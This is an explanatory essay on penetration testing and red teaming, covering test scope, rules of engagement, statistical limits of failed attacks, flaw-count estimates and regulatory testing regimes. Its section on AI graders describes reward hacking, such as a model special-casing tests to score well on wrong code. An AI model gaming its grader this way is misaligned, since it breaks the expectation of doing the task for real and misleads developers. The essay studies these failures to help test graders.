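# Penetration testing and red teaming as tests of security measures and AI graders

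## What is being tested, and who does the testing

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a defined target, such as a website or an office network, to find and demonstrate weaknesses. A red team is a group that imitates a particular adversary pursuing a goal, and its exercises usually test whether the defenders notice and respond as well as whether they keep the intruder out. Organisations pay for both and treat the results as evidence that their systems are secure, or at least secure enough. AI developers similarly test the automatic graders that score a model's work during training, by trying to get a high score with bad work before they let a model train against the grader.

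The phrase "security measure" can mean a protection, such as an alarm, camera or guard, or it can mean a number or verdict about such protections. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a handbook by practising testers, uses the first sense. One of its sample questions for clients is whether they have documented all their physical security measures. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of advice from the US standards agency NIST, is closer to the second sense. It describes tests as a way to measure how far an organisation complies with its own rules on passwords and software updates. From here on, "safeguard" means the protection, and "measure" always means the number or verdict.

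A penetration test begins as a search for holes in safeguards, and its result becomes a measure once a budget, a contract or a licence to operate depends on it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists both finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as purposes of the same techniques. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), firms that handle payment cards must commission a test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally separate from the people who manage the target.

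A firm in that position pays for a test both to find its vulnerabilities and to get the paperwork it needs. A cheap, narrow test that finds nothing would serve the second purpose well. PTES advises clients against making compliance the main goal because "compliance does not equal security".

### An ordinary test, from contract to retest

A retailer might hire two people for eight days to attack its online shop, which is a normal size for a penetration test. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports interviews with twelve professional testers, mainly in Central Europe, whose penetration tests took one or two people five to ten days.

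A test starts with its scope, which sets the systems and people it may target and the methods it may use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for tests of government departments and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the client and the testing company to agree on the system, the threats it has to withstand, its component technologies and the types of test. The managers who own the risk have to take part and state their concerns. If the client asks for a test that will not reveal much, for instance because the project is at the wrong stage, the company has to explain this. If the client insists, the company has to record its advice in the final report.

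Rules of engagement then set out how the testers may attack, including the hours of testing, how far to go after breaking in, and what to do if they find that a real intruder has already broken in. The parties also need to agree on when the test ends. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests several possible end points, including when the testers see restricted data, gain control of the network domain that administrators use, or fail to compromise anything.

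Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many places, so the client signs an authorisation before testing begins. Garfinkel (2003), in *Under Attack*, reports that the trade calls this document a "get out of jail free card". Garfinkel, a technology writer, had let a security company attack a home server and noticed that the company simply assumed the permission was Garfinkel's to give. Garfinkel had also heard of a testing firm that accidentally broke into a company that shared a leased line with its client, and a lawsuit followed. Careful testers therefore check that the client owns every address to be tested, and they ask hosting companies for separate consent.

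The attack begins with an inventory of the machines and services that the testers can reach. Automated scanners help with this and also list possible weaknesses. Penetration testers go further than a scan by exploiting the weaknesses to see what an attacker would gain. When testing web applications, Happe and Cito's interviewees spent most of their time on access rights, logging in as one customer and trying to fetch another customer's data. To prove access without copying anyone's records, a tester can take a screenshot of the database's structure.

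Such testing can do damage. The automated tool that attacked Garfinkel's server found a script that needed ten seconds of processor time and called it thirty times a minute. The system load rose from about 0.5 to 27, the error logs filled the disk, and mail stopped arriving. The tool exposed two real flaws in scripts that Garfinkel had written, but missed a flaw he considered much bigger.

After the attack, the testers remove whatever they left behind and write the report. A finding is a weakness they have confirmed and reported. CHECK testers must rate each finding high, medium, low or informational and propose a fix. The rating combines a standard severity score with the harm to the client and any other safeguards in the way, so the same flaw can be serious in one company and minor in another. The report must also list which machines were out of scope and which restrictions the client imposed,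 because the ratings don't show these limits.

The last step is the retest, in which the testers check whether the client's repairs have fixed the flaws they found. PTES recommends that the contract set a deadline for this, partly because testers who promise open-ended retesting may wait a long time to be paid. A retest usually covers only the flaws already found, so it is much narrower than the original test.

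### How much the testers know

In a black-box test, the client tells the testers nothing beyond the scope. In a white-box test, they get full details of the system, possibly including its source code. In a grey-box test, they get something in between, typically a few login accounts or a description of the architecture.

Most testers prefer to have diagrams of the system, although black-box testing sounds more realistic because a criminal gets none. Happe and Cito's interviewees overwhelmingly recommended moving towards white-box testing because it saves time and covers more of the system, though full source code reviews are rare because they cost so much. The PCI Security Standards Council sees very little value in black-box tests for its own purposes. A criminal may have months to work out how the shop's systems fit together, while the two testers have eight days, and the documents make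 up for some of that difference.

### What a red team does differently

Now suppose the retailer hires a red team to get into the customer database by any route through the company. Happe and Cito's interviewees described teams of three or four people working for thirty days or more, always covertly. The team knows little beyond its objective. It might begin by looking up staff in public sources and picking someone to deceive. Once inside, it quietly maps how the company works and makes its attacks resemble ordinary traffic. An internal penetration test often aims for full administrator rights over the network, which a red team would treat only as a means of reaching the database.

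Clients commonly switch off firewalls and rate limits for a penetration test so that the testers can work faster. A red team has to get past these safeguards and the staff who watch them, because the exercise also tests how the defenders react. Radack notes that upper management knows about a covert test and has approved it, but the IT staff do not know about it. Radack says such a test gives a better indication of everyday security, but costs more and does not identify every vulnerability. A team that reaches the database through a deceived employee has no reason to examine the payment page. The retailer therefore gets a list of flaws from the penetration testers, while the red team describes one or a few routes and whether anyone noticed. Some financial regulators require banks to undergo red team exercises.

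### From tiger teams to a trade

The practice took shape in the US military in the early 1970s, when "tiger teams" attacked computers that were supposed to keep secret files from users without clearance. Schell (1979) describes several of these attacks first-hand in *Computer Security*. The team worked as a legitimate user with limited access and in every case found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, the testers got the computer to print the password file just by requesting it by name.

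Their best-known target was Multics, a shared computer system from Honeywell designed with security as a main goal. Van Vleck tells the developers' side of the story in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*. The testers used a bug in an obsolete interface to copy the password file, then worked out how to reverse the scrambling that protected the passwords. At a meeting, they handed Van Vleck a slip of paper with his password on it. Honeywell later produced a new version that corrected all the reported flaws. Schell writes that the team broke in again through a hole the corrections had created.

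Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered the system secure enough already. The Air Force then had the system attacked to get evidence. Afterwards, a Honeywell press release stated that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. Karger and Schell call this statement inaccurate, and it is an early example of treating a list of discovered vulnerabilities as proof that a system is secure.

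A few companies outside defence took up the practice in the 1980s, according to Garfinkel, and large computer firms later sold it as a service. eWEEK's *Big Blue Hacker for Hire* (2001) quotes an IBM vice president who called it "ethical hacking" and offered to break into customers' companies for a fee. Panettieri's *Back to School?* gives prices from $1,400 for a single server to $100,000 or more for an attack across a company's servers and network. British government services must now run such tests frequently as they build, under the official guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*.

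### Graders as targets

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model, called the policy, by trial and error. In each round, the policy receives a task, such as a programming problem, and produces an answer, or often several. A grader gives each answer a numerical score. The training program then adjusts the policy's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A training run may contain a great many rounds.

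The grader can be a set of software tests, another program, or an AI judge with written instructions. It can also be a reward model, which developers build from human preferences. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers fit a model $r$ that gives the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual form, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

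$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has looked at. Developers want one for this reason, but it also creates the risk, because many of those answers may be unlike anything in the human comparisons.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing the intended task. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the grader runs four tests, expecting "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 1900 and 2023. A correct program applies the calendar rule. Anyone who can see or guess the tests could instead write one line that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year. That line is an exploit. It passes all four tests and gets the same full score as the correct program, but it gives the wrong answer for 2028.

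Training will reinforce both. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and $R(x, y)$ for the grader's score. In its simplest form, training changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \right]$$

which means that it raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to that answer's score. (Practical methods first subtract something like an average score, so that below-average answers become less likely.) The real quality of the work appears nowhere in the formula. If the grader cannot tell the two leap-year programs apart, neither can the training.

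Hard tasks make this worse. In an example with invented numbers, the policy writes 1,000 programs for a problem it cannot yet solve. The 995 genuine attempts all fail, and the five programs that special-case the tests pass. Only those five get a positive score, so the update reinforces only special-casing.

In this sense the policy attacks its own grader, and it can do so without any intention to cheat. Like a human attacker, reinforcement learning tries many things and repeats what works, but on a scale that no team of testers could match. A successful attack here defeats a measure rather than a safeguard such as a burglar alarm, as when the one-line program gets a perfect score for wrong work.

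Developers can look for such exploits first by attacking the grader themselves, as security testers do. They too have to choose between black-box access, where the attacker sees only scores, and white-box access, where the attacker can read the tests or the reward model's weights. Like the retailer with its eight-day test and the Air Force with Multics, they also have to decide what they can learn from attacking a measure before relying on it. If the attack succeeds, they have an exploit that they can repeat and show to others. If it fails, what they learn depends on who tried, for how long, and what the rules let them touch.

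## What a failed attack can prove

A break-in proves that the retailer's shop has a weakness, but eight days of failed attempts don't prove that it has none. A third tester might have got in, or the same two might have succeeded on the ninth day. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a mid-1970s tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, attributes this imbalance to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. To prove that a system achieves this, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

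### The badness-ometer

*Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006) compares penetration tests to a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". McGraw was mostly criticizing automated tools that run a fixed set of attacks on a program without looking at its code. If those attacks work, the software is in very bad shape. If they all fail, the owner has learned only that the program withstands those attacks.

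McGraw thought tests worked better on networks, because networks consist of familiar parts with known correct settings. A tester can check that the firewall blocks certain ports and that the mail program is up to date. A company's own software has no standard list of things to check. McGraw also asked how a client could tell whether it had received all the results, and whether knowing two of five ways into a system was good or bad. In practice the client is in a worse position, because it doesn't know there are five.

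The article drew a reply on a mailing list about secure programming. Nash (2006), in *ddj*, granted that no test can try every attack but defended penetration testing. Nash argued that good testers follow what criminals are currently doing, so their attempts resemble real ones, and that only an attack on the installed system shows its real attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can reach it. A new application may have a few thousand lines of original code and millions of lines in other people's components, and reviewing the original code won't show how those components have been set up. McGraw agreed that bad decisions about the installed software can undo any amount of code review, and that penetration testing is ideal for catching them. But McGraw still held that a test shows only how bad security is, and told clients never to treat the results as a list of repairs that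 would make them secure.

The two positions are compatible, because Nash was mainly describing which flaws a test can find and McGraw what a pass means. Nash's more useful suggestion was to test something narrower than whether an application is "secure enough", such as whether known automatic attacks work on it or whether the latest Microsoft update has changed anything a tester can detect. Schneier also recommends narrower tests in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* Given enough time and money, a test will find vulnerabilities, so Schneier sees no point in paying to prove that they exist. Schneier would limit the test to critical flaws that criminals commonly exploit and that the client intends to fix.

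### Claims that a test can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, works out which claims about security an observation could contradict. A break-in shows that a system does not avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can show that a system will avoid them, because a break-in could still happen later.

The claim that a safeguard $X$, such as a long password, is sufficient means that every system with $X$ belongs to $Y$. A single successful attack on a system with $X$ refutes it. The claim that $X$ is necessary means that no system without $X$ belongs to $Y$. To refute that, someone would have to produce a system that lacks $X$ and is known to be in $Y$, which is impossible. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that customers need longer passwords, since someone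 could still guess Herley's.

Safeguards therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation justifies removing one. The retailer could switch off its limit on login attempts and have the testers try again. If they now get in, the limit was helping to keep them out. If they fail again, that doesn't prove the limit is unnecessary, because a more persistent attacker might still have succeeded without it.

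Penetration testing therefore suits claims of sufficiency. A failed attack gives such a claim a little more support, but only if the attack could have refuted it. Herley's example of a claim that can't be refuted includes the condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which nobody can convincingly show was met. The retailer would do better to claim that a pair of experienced testers with ordinary customer accounts and the architecture diagrams cannot read another customer's orders within eight days. One pair can refute that claim, and if they fail, the client knows which claim they failed to refute.

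*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) argues that even a mathematical proof cannot guarantee that a program is secure. Its best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof that programs running on it could not read each other's secrets. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof covered a model of the system in which timing did not matter, so Spectre did not expose an error in it.

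Testers can miss a flaw for the same reason. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping pictures, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped part was still in the file. A tester who looked at the cropped picture would have passed the tool, no matter how long they tested it, unless they had realized that cropping should delete data. Böhme recommends looking for a counterexample to each security claim, fixing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking for the next counterexample.

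### What 300 failures are worth

Statistics can put a number on a run of failures, provided that the attempts behave like independent draws from one source. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

If some value of $p$ makes this chance smaller than 5%, a tester who has seen $n$ failures can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, so

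$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failures, the success rate of that kind of attempt is below about 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, all 300 attempts would fail only 4.9% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule behind this estimate to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong in more than 30 cases.

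Even when its assumptions hold, the bound gives little assurance against someone who can try many times. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1%. A tester who makes 300 attempts will probably fail every time, but an attacker who makes 10,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once, and a training run may make far more attempts. The tester would need three million straight failures to lower the bound to one in a million.

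The assumptions rarely hold in a penetration test. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists them as independent events and a constant probability. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten ideas with thirty small variations each, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The tester then has ten independent failures, and the exact bound is 26%.

An adversary who chooses the attack is a more serious problem for the argument, because a larger sample wouldn't solve it. Suppose the shop's software mishandles an order for a negative number of items and pays the customer instead of charging them. A tester replays 300 orders drawn at random from last month's sales. None has a negative quantity, all 300 go through without error, and the tester correctly concludes that the software mishandles fewer than about 1% of orders like these. A thief who suspects the flaw types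 −1 and succeeds every time. The $p$ in the formula is an average over the tester's mix of attempts, but the thief needs only the best attempt. Replaying three million ordinary orders would lower the bound to one in a million, but the thief's order would still work.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Clients usually want to know how many flaws remain after a test. Ecologists have a similar problem when counting frogs in a pond, so they catch some, mark and release them, and come back later for a second catch. If most of the second catch is already marked, they have probably missed few frogs. Software engineers borrowed the method for code and design reviews, treating each reviewer's list of defects as a catch. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed using it for security flaws.

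Suppose that tester A finds 12 flaws, tester B finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. A found 4 of B's 10 flaws, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, A must have found about 40% of the total too. So the 12 flaws on A's list are 40% of the total, which must be about 30:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

Together the two have seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain unfound. For numbers this small, Geer recommends a corrected formula, $(n_A+1)(n_B+1)/(m+1) - 1$, which gives an estimated total of 27.6 flaws.

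Suppose the client leaves everything unrepaired and hires A again instead of B. A finds 12 flaws, 10 of them old. The estimate becomes 12 × 12 / 10 = 14.4, and A has seen 14 flaws, so the system looks almost fully explored. That is wrong, because A and B found 18 between them. A's second visit mostly measured how consistently A finds the same kinds of flaws. *Red Team Methodology* adds that red teams carry knowledge and skills from one assessment into the next. Clients normally welcome this, but it can make some questions harder to answer. A tester who remembers where last year's flaws were will find them again more easily, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

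According to Geer, the frog count works only if marking does not change a frog's behaviour, the marked frogs mix with the others, every frog is equally easy to catch, and the population stays the same between catches. Security flaws are far from equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, each of which any tester finds with probability 90%, and 40 hard ones, each with probability 5%. Two testers who work independently will each find about 11 flaws and share about 8.2 of them. The formula then gives roughly 15 flaws, when the true number is 50. Real testers also share training and tools, which tends to increase the overlap and lower the estimate further. The estimate can also be too high. If the client assigns A to the payment page and B to the login page, they will share almost no flaws even if together they have found nearly all of them.

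The population of flaws also changes if the client repairs A's 12 flaws before B starts. B then can't find any of them, so the overlap is zero. The simple formula gives no answer, and the corrected one gives a meaningless 142. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of Geer's scheme in which a code review team finds vulnerabilities, nobody fixes them, and the quality assurance team then looks for them independently. It warns that the result may have little value when developers change the code quickly. The scheme also requires a company to leave known holes open, which is easier to justify before a product's release than on a live shop.

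Geer gives a second method that allows repairs. The ecologist removes the first catch from the pond, then hunts again for the same length of time. If each hunt catches the same share of the frogs present, the total is $n_1^2/(n_1-n_2)$. If a tester finds 12 flaws and, after they are repaired, finds 6 new ones in another eight days, the estimated original total is 144 / 6 = 24. But the method doesn't help a client who keeps hiring A. If A comes back after the repairs and finds only 2 new flaws, the estimate is 144 / 10, or 14.4 again.

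Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If A reports a missing access check on the orders page and B reports one on the invoices page, a single faulty function may cause both. Counting five shared flaws instead of four lowers the estimate from 30 to 24, and counting three raises it to 40. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where laboratory errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches twice, which makes the population look too large.

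Security testers can rarely check such estimates, because they don't know the true number of flaws. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) did know the true number of AI agent actions, because the test environments kept their own complete records. Three incomplete logs stood in for the testers. When the logs lost records independently and Theodoro could match them exactly, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the first two logs lose a fifth more of their records of actions that the third could not record. The interval now contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nobody could have spotted the failure from the estimate alone. Inexact matching also reduced coverage, from 95% to 40%, in one of the two environments. Theodoro recommends checking the design of the logs beforehand,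 and a client who wants an overlap estimate would likewise have to ask how the testers worked.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that counting undiscovered vulnerabilities makes no sense because they are in practice unlimited, and that organisations should instead put their effort into fast repairs and systems that can survive an intrusion. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about how programs behave. The theorem seems to establish less than Spring needs, because a particular program may have few flaws or none even if no method can list every flaw in every program. Spring's stronger argument is that whether something is a vulnerability depends on the owner's policy. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone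 who asks is vulnerable only if its owner did not mean it to be public. The total that the overlap formula estimates can therefore change when the policy does, even if the software stays the same.

### Testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows from ecology in a different way, for automated testing. A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* treats each input as a captured animal, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the animal's species. The researcher then estimates how likely the next input is to reveal a new species.

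A standard estimate, known as Good-Turing, needs only the number of species that have turned up exactly once, $f_1$, and the number of inputs so far, $n$:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, imagine that any one input from the sample had come last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs. If a million inputs have produced 50 paths that occurred once each, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million. If any vulnerability would show up as a new path, the chance that the next input reveals one can be no higher. The fuzzer's owner can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk even when the fuzzer has found no vulnerability.

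*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies the same ratio to the chance that a user runs into an undiscovered defect, and tests it on artificial populations where the true chance is known. For samples of 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true value 0.277. The average estimate was slightly too high at every sample size, which is the safer error, but the estimate from a single sample can still be too low.

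Fuzzers don't draw their inputs independently. AFL, the one Böhme studied, favours inputs similar to those that have already triggered new behaviour in the program. Böhme ran it on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the inputs accumulated. This is decent evidence that the method still works when its assumptions are moderately violated. A human adversary who reads the code and constructs one input violates them much more. The estimate also covers only what that fuzzer can reach and recognise. For example, a fuzzer that never logs in will not find a flaw that appears only when someone logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, however long it runs.

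The figures can also mislead because they are rates per input. Böhme imagines a client who demands a discovery probability of at most $10^{-8}$. Google's fuzzing service was then generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion for each. At that pace, the client's limit would still allow up to 2,000 expected discoveries a day in each project.

### What it costs to break in

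Testers can also measure the attacker's effort instead of counting flaws or failures. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get past a safeguard its work factor. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* compares work factor to the ratings for safes, which state how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. It also quotes Schudel and Wood's hypothesis that an adversary's work factor can be quantified for whole information systems.

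*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system. Using the lowest cost avoids the problem with the 3/n bound, because an adversary who chooses the attack will choose the cheapest. Schechter proposes that a company find this cost by offering money for exploits. If someone sells the company a working exploit for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000. If the company repairs every reported flaw, keeps the $5,000 offer open and receives no more reports, it can claim that the cost is now at least $5,000.

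The upper limit is as reliable as the result of any successful attack. The lower limit is based on failed attacks, though by a larger group of people with a reason to try. It depends on the assumption that everyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward has heard of the offer, has looked, and would rather take the company's reward than sell the flaw to a criminal. For a popular operating system, this is at least plausible. For the retailer's shop, which few researchers have any reason to study, an unclaimed reward may just mean that nobody looked.

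Ozment (2004) supports the idea in *Bug Auctions* but doubts that companies could afford it. In one example, a company advertises that its reward has reached $1,018 after 32 days without a report. To keep making such claims, the company has to pay for every new flaw. New flaws are often found in quick succession just after release, when customers start using the product in ways the testers hadn't foreseen. With a standing reward of $20,000, fifteen reports would cost $300,000. The repairs might also make the product look worse than a competitor's untested one.

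Saltzer and Schroeder had already pointed out the main difficulty. The password calculation works because the attacker can only guess, but most real break-ins depend on finding a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate beforehand how long that will take. The effort required can also fall, because the first person to find a flaw may need months, but once they publish a working exploit, the next attacker only has to download it.

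## What scope and rules of engagement leave untested

The scope and rules of engagement exclude many kinds of attack before testing starts. Most of the usual exclusions are justified by law, safety or cost. But these reasons don't stop criminals, so each exclusion leaves untested some attack that could really happen.

### What clients rule out, and why

Suppliers set the clearest legal limit on scope. The retailer can let testers attack its own shop, but they need separate consent from the company that hosts the shop, the cloud service that stores its data and the firm that watches its network for intruders. According to PTES, some cloud providers want request forms or a fixed schedule. If the host agrees only to a test of the shop's web pages, the testers have to stop there. PTES advises them to warn the client that such a test won't find holes in the underlying machines that an attacker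 could still use to take over the shop. In a cloud service, several organisations' data may also sit on the same physical disk, and PTES says the separation between them is often very lax, though that may be out of date for the big providers. Where it is lax, an attacker could rent space next to the retailer's and break in from there, which no test of the shop itself would reveal.

Attacks on staff also raise legal problems. European privacy law, for instance, can limit how testers may deceive people. Under PTES, the client should approve every cover story in writing. PTES also states that most successful attacks use lures such as pornography, Viagra and free iPods, some of which a company may not accept. The testers might therefore send a dull email about a missed parcel instead. If nobody clicks, the retailer still doesn't know whether its staff would resist the lures it ruled out.

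Safety explains most limits on methods. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods or crashes a system so that customers can't use it. PTES recommends testing this on an identical copy of the system. Such a test can show whether the software fails, but not how the company would cope if its real shop went down the week before Christmas. PTES also has testers ask which machines are fragile, for example because they are old, unpatched or prone to crashing. Clients have good reason to leave these machines out, given what an automated test did to Garfinkel's home server, but missing patches also make a machine easier to break into.

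Some clients require all testing to happen outside business hours, so that a crash does less harm. The testers then never try attacks that would blend into daytime traffic or that depend on a busy help desk to reset a password. Testers who prove their access with a screenshot, instead of copying all the data as a thief would, also can't show whether anyone would notice a million records leaving the network.

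Cost limits how long and how thoroughly testers work. PTES gives the example of a client paying $100,000 to test 100 internet addresses, or $1,000 each. At that rate, the testers would get $1,000 for a single critical application, which takes far more work than an ordinary address. PTES warns that underpriced work motivates a firm to do an incomplete job, yet the final report would still list the application as tested.

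Scope is also hard to change, for both financial and legal reasons. Suppose the retailer's testers find a forgotten server that isn't on the list. PTES calls for a new signed agreement for any work outside the original scope, which protects testers from unpaid work and legal disputes, but a criminal who finds the server can use it immediately.

### Narrowing the scope to pass

A client can also exclude a system because the testers would probably break into it. In *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, an article for the IT auditors' association ISACA, Michel (2017) argues that restricting the scope to get favourable results threatens a test's external validity, which is the extent to which its results hold outside the conditions of the test. In Michel's worst example, a client offered two internet addresses for testing as an indication of the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. Other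 clients left out the systems that control who can log in to everything else, or set a timetable too short for anyone to take over the whole network. Michel reports that companies still gain accreditation with tests like these.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave companies a way to sell into a federal IT budget of about $80 billion a year. A company that wants those sales has a commercial reason to get the approval, whether or not it cares about security. In the payment card scheme, the company and the assessor it hires determine the scope, and the penetration testers' contract covers what is in it. Even honest, skilled and independent testers may therefore have nothing important to attack.

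Michel, a professional tester, draws on experience and stories from the trade but gives no counts, so the article can't establish how common this is. Testing companies also have an interest in wider scopes. In one kind of story, a company is baffled when testers with a wider scope break into an already accredited system. That would be expected if the first scope left out the weak parts, but the later testers might also have been more skilled.

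The client's reason for excluding something doesn't change what the test covered. The retailer might leave out its hosting company because the law requires it or because it suspects the host's security is terrible, but in both cases nobody attacked the host. Michel therefore suggests that anyone relying on the result ask what the client excluded and why, how many hours the testers spent, and whether they attacked the live system or a copy. Michel would also like a second check like the one in aviation. When US Air Force specialists test measuring instruments, assessors independently recheck 5% of their output, and if a laboratory loses its certification, its past work is audited again. In 2017, Michel knew of no security scheme with an equivalent.

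### Europe's rules for testing banks

European regulators have taken some of these choices away from the company being tested. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers "threat-led penetration testing", which is actually a red team exercise based on the attackers a particular company is likely to face. It applies to the most important banks, large payment companies and insurers, clearing houses and major exchanges, unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified. The European Commission modelled the rules on TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests, and based the time limits on experience with that framework.

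A test starts when the authority notifies the bank, which then has six months to submit a scope. An outside intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, including any staff passwords already in circulation. The bank chooses at least three attack scenarios, at most one of them speculative. They must include one that threatens the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one its confidentiality. The testers then attack the live systems behind the bank's important functions for at least 12 weeks, compared with the eight days the retailer's testers had.

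As in other covert tests, the defenders don't know that a test is under way. According to the European Commission, security staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would alter the outcome. The only people who know are a small control team inside the bank, the bank's top management, the authority and the firms carrying out the test, and they use a code name where possible. If a defender detects the testers, the control team has to contain the alarm and propose a way to continue in secret.

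Twelve weeks is still short for a patient attacker, so when the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them go on to the next stage. For example, if they spend five weeks failing to get past the bank's email filters, the control team could give them an ordinary employee's account, and they could spend the other seven weeks finding out how far an intruder would get from there. Without this help, one strong safeguard at the edge of the network would leave everything behind it untested. But a test that uses a leg-up no longer shows that an outsider could get all the way in, so the testers have to record each leg-up in their report.

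A bank that uses its own employees as testers has to hire external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. The rule brings in people who don't depend on the bank for their jobs. But returning testers tend to find less, and the rule only partly addresses this, because a bank could apparently hire the same external firm each time.

The bank still chooses which functions the testers attack. It must list all the functions it considers critical or important and explain every omission, and both its management and the authority must approve the scope. This is a big improvement on using two addresses to represent a cloud, because an outsider can see what is missing and object. But the authority starts from the bank's list, so it will have trouble noticing a dependency the bank has overlooked.

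Safety limits also bar testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions, from destroying equipment and from adding systems to the scope without authorisation. Since one scenario has to involve a loss of service, testers presumably have to stop once they have shown that they could switch off payments. The test therefore doesn't show how the bank would manage after two days without payments.

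The authority's attestation also doesn't have to show how well the bank did. It must include the test dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers didn't test, the length of the active phase and whether internal testers took part. It can leave out which targets the testers reached and how many leg-ups they needed, which the authority learns from a separate summary report. A bank whose testers reached every target could therefore receive much the same attestation as one whose testers reached none.

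### What tests of American weapons found

Companies rarely publish their test results, so most public results come from governments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapon systems for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It also interviewed the military test organisations, the National Security Agency and officials from nine weapons programmes. GAO picked the nine to cover every service and several kinds of weapon, so they aren't a representative sample. To keep the report unclassified, GAO named no weapon and left some examples vague.

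Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise a mission. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed them when installing the software. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

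The defenders often noticed nothing. One team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. On one system the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

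The testers achieved this under tight restrictions. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally didn't attack industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks as a way in, and a third worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the weapon's outside connections. With so little time, teams looked for the easiest way in rather than trying to list every flaw. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a small part of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

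Some restrictions were sensible. In some tests, just scanning a weapon system to see what was running shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after a scan. GAO doesn't dispute the practical reasons for limiting tests.

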